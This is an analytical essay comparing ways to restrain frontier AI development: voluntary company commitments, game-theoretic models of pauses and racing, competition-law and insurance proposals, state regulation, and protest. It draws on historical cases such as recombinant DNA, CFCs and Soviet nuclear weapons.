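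Broken promises are hard to detect when companies publish little. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to 16 companies. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it, so a zero could mean silence instead of a broken promise, and a customer or campaigner deciding whether to punish the company can't tell which.

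Even successful deterrence leaves some danger. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Before monitoring costs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 units to each country, an undetected breach 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when

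q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least about 32 per cent. At that level a calculating government would comply, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

In Gan's example, inspectors also have less time to act as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so the rival would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause but under six months two years later. Faster detection costs more, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. Gan made up the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the example shows that an inspection system that is fast enough when a pause begins may become too slow later.

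### Three companies or ten

If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a pause, the chance that all n companies keep it is 0.9ⁿ, or about 73 per cent for three companies and 35 per cent for ten. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten keep it, each would have to be about 99 per cent reliable.

Companies don't decide independently. If they all trusted the same inspector and stayed in or left together, the chance that all of them stayed in could remain at 90 per cent however many there were. So a shared source of information can help even if it doesn't make any individual company more trustworthy.

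More competitors may also make each company less willing to wait. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated danger before an AI company will accept it. With N companies, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. N multiplies r because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds but enjoys the full benefit of arriving sooner. The second part of the formula is the temptation to take the prize from rivals.

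In Gan's example the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two companies, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. If a common rule bound them all, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent, because no company could gain on another. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, and the White House Accord doesn't slow the race in the model because it sets no limit on speed.

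Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and chose κ to produce the racing speed he had assumed. His model shows why a common rule could matter much more than a lone promise, but not how large the real difference is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. Their two companies can watch each other's progress and change speed at any time, whereas Gan's choose one pace and keep to it. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and the danger grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety research. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, self-interest leads them to hold back without any law. Between these extremes, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

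Restraint becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Frontier AI companies have unreleased models, so the more hopeful result depends partly on letting outsiders see them.

### How the routes depend on one another

Governments have often turned private rules into public ones, as with fission secrecy, recombinant DNA and DNA screening. This extends the rules to people who never volunteered, but it doesn't always make them stricter, as the first federal guidance on DNA screening showed. It can also be slow. A binding federal rule on DNA screening came 17 years after the companies' own codes.

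A company can also make a promise in the hope of avoiding a law. Under the shadow of hierarchy, the threat that the state will legislate, this hope can motivate both companies that sincerely intend to govern themselves and companies that are stalling. The 2023 White House promises were supposed to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and they may have made a law seem less urgent. But Congress often fails to legislate even when companies ask it to, as happened with facial recognition, so it would be wrong to blame the promises for most of the delay in passing a law.

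AI companies may need the state's help even to restrain themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that American competition law could treat an agreement to pause development as an illegal restriction of output. A company that paused entirely on its own would probably not break the law, but in Gan's model a lone pause achieves the least. A government could solve this by requiring the pause or by exempting it from competition law.

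*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes combining the company and state routes. The state would require frontier companies to carry insurance, preferably from an insurer they owned jointly. The insurer would set safety standards for its members with the government's approval, which would protect their cooperation on safety from competition law. Companies could not escape the rules by refusing to join. They would also have a financial reason to watch one another, since all members would help pay for an accident caused by one member's carelessness.

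Protest can give politicians a reason to act, and experts can tell them what to do. Harrison found this combination in Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991. A mass movement had already forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. American and Soviet specialists had no mass following in Kazakhstan, but they then helped persuade two US senators to create a programme that paid for removing and destroying the weapons. The programme also provided technical help, which the protesters could not have provided themselves.

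The CFC case was similar. Scientists advised American officials on a treaty, Friends of the Earth organised boycotts of aerosols, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. Harrison is unsure how much the boycotts contributed, because some chemical companies had begun to see a profitable market in substitutes.

*Beyond Training* rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern AI in use, but finds that companies have an advantage in one area, keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough to monitor. An inspector can check that reasoning only if the developer has trained the model in a way that keeps it readable.

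### Is state control always stronger?

Of the four routes, only the state can bind people who never agreed to a restraint. But state control doesn't always work better. Governments are least reliable when they want the technology themselves, as with Soviet biological weapons and police use of facial recognition. A government that takes a share of the revenue from chip sales also has a reason to let them continue.

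Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* describes a review which concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The review searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which reported enough detail for a combined analysis. Trade and finance treaties were the exception, and enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the rest. This fits the contrast between the nuclear treaty and the biological convention. But we can learn little about any one treaty from an average over such different agreements.

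Official approval doesn't guarantee careful scrutiny either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competition. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations as it tried to catch up with Airbus. But the state failed too, because the Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's staff. An AI regulator that relied on companies' own tests could make the same mistake.

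State control works better than a voluntary promise when officials can see what is happening, don't want the technology for themselves and are willing to punish offenders. Without these conditions, a law may still help, but a well-placed customer or journal editor can sometimes achieve more.

### Why any ranking is fragile

Well-known cases are a poor sample. Suppose 100 campaigns try to stop a technology and 10 succeed. If historians remember every success but only one failure in ten, they will study 10 successes and 9 failures, and conclude that campaigns succeed about half the time when the true rate is 10 per cent.

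Maas argues in an essay for Verfassungsblog that governments' quiet decisions to abandon a weapon are easy to overlook, so a ranking based on famous cases could overrate protesters and underrate officials. He has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, compared with six in Loke's study. Many of Maas's cases still need investigation, but a random sample from such a list would be a better basis for comparison than studying Asilomar again.

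The routes also tackle problems that differ in difficulty. The biologists of 1974 asked for a few months' delay in a small field, while PauseAI wants some of the world's most valuable companies to stop their main work. PauseAI's lack of success so far therefore doesn't show that protest is weaker than scientific self-restraint. Even in facial recognition, the fairest comparison of the nine, the routes had different targets, from a vendor's error rates to a police department's right to search.

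Finally, credit is hard to divide when routes depend on each other. In Gan's model, companies move too fast because they are competing for a prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition first closes about 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each company already counts the full danger from its own research, removing the competition closes only about 39 per cent. Both figures are correct within the model, because the effect of removing one cause depends on whether the other is still present. Credit for Europe's freeze on GM crops is hard to divide between protesters and sceptical governments for the same reason.
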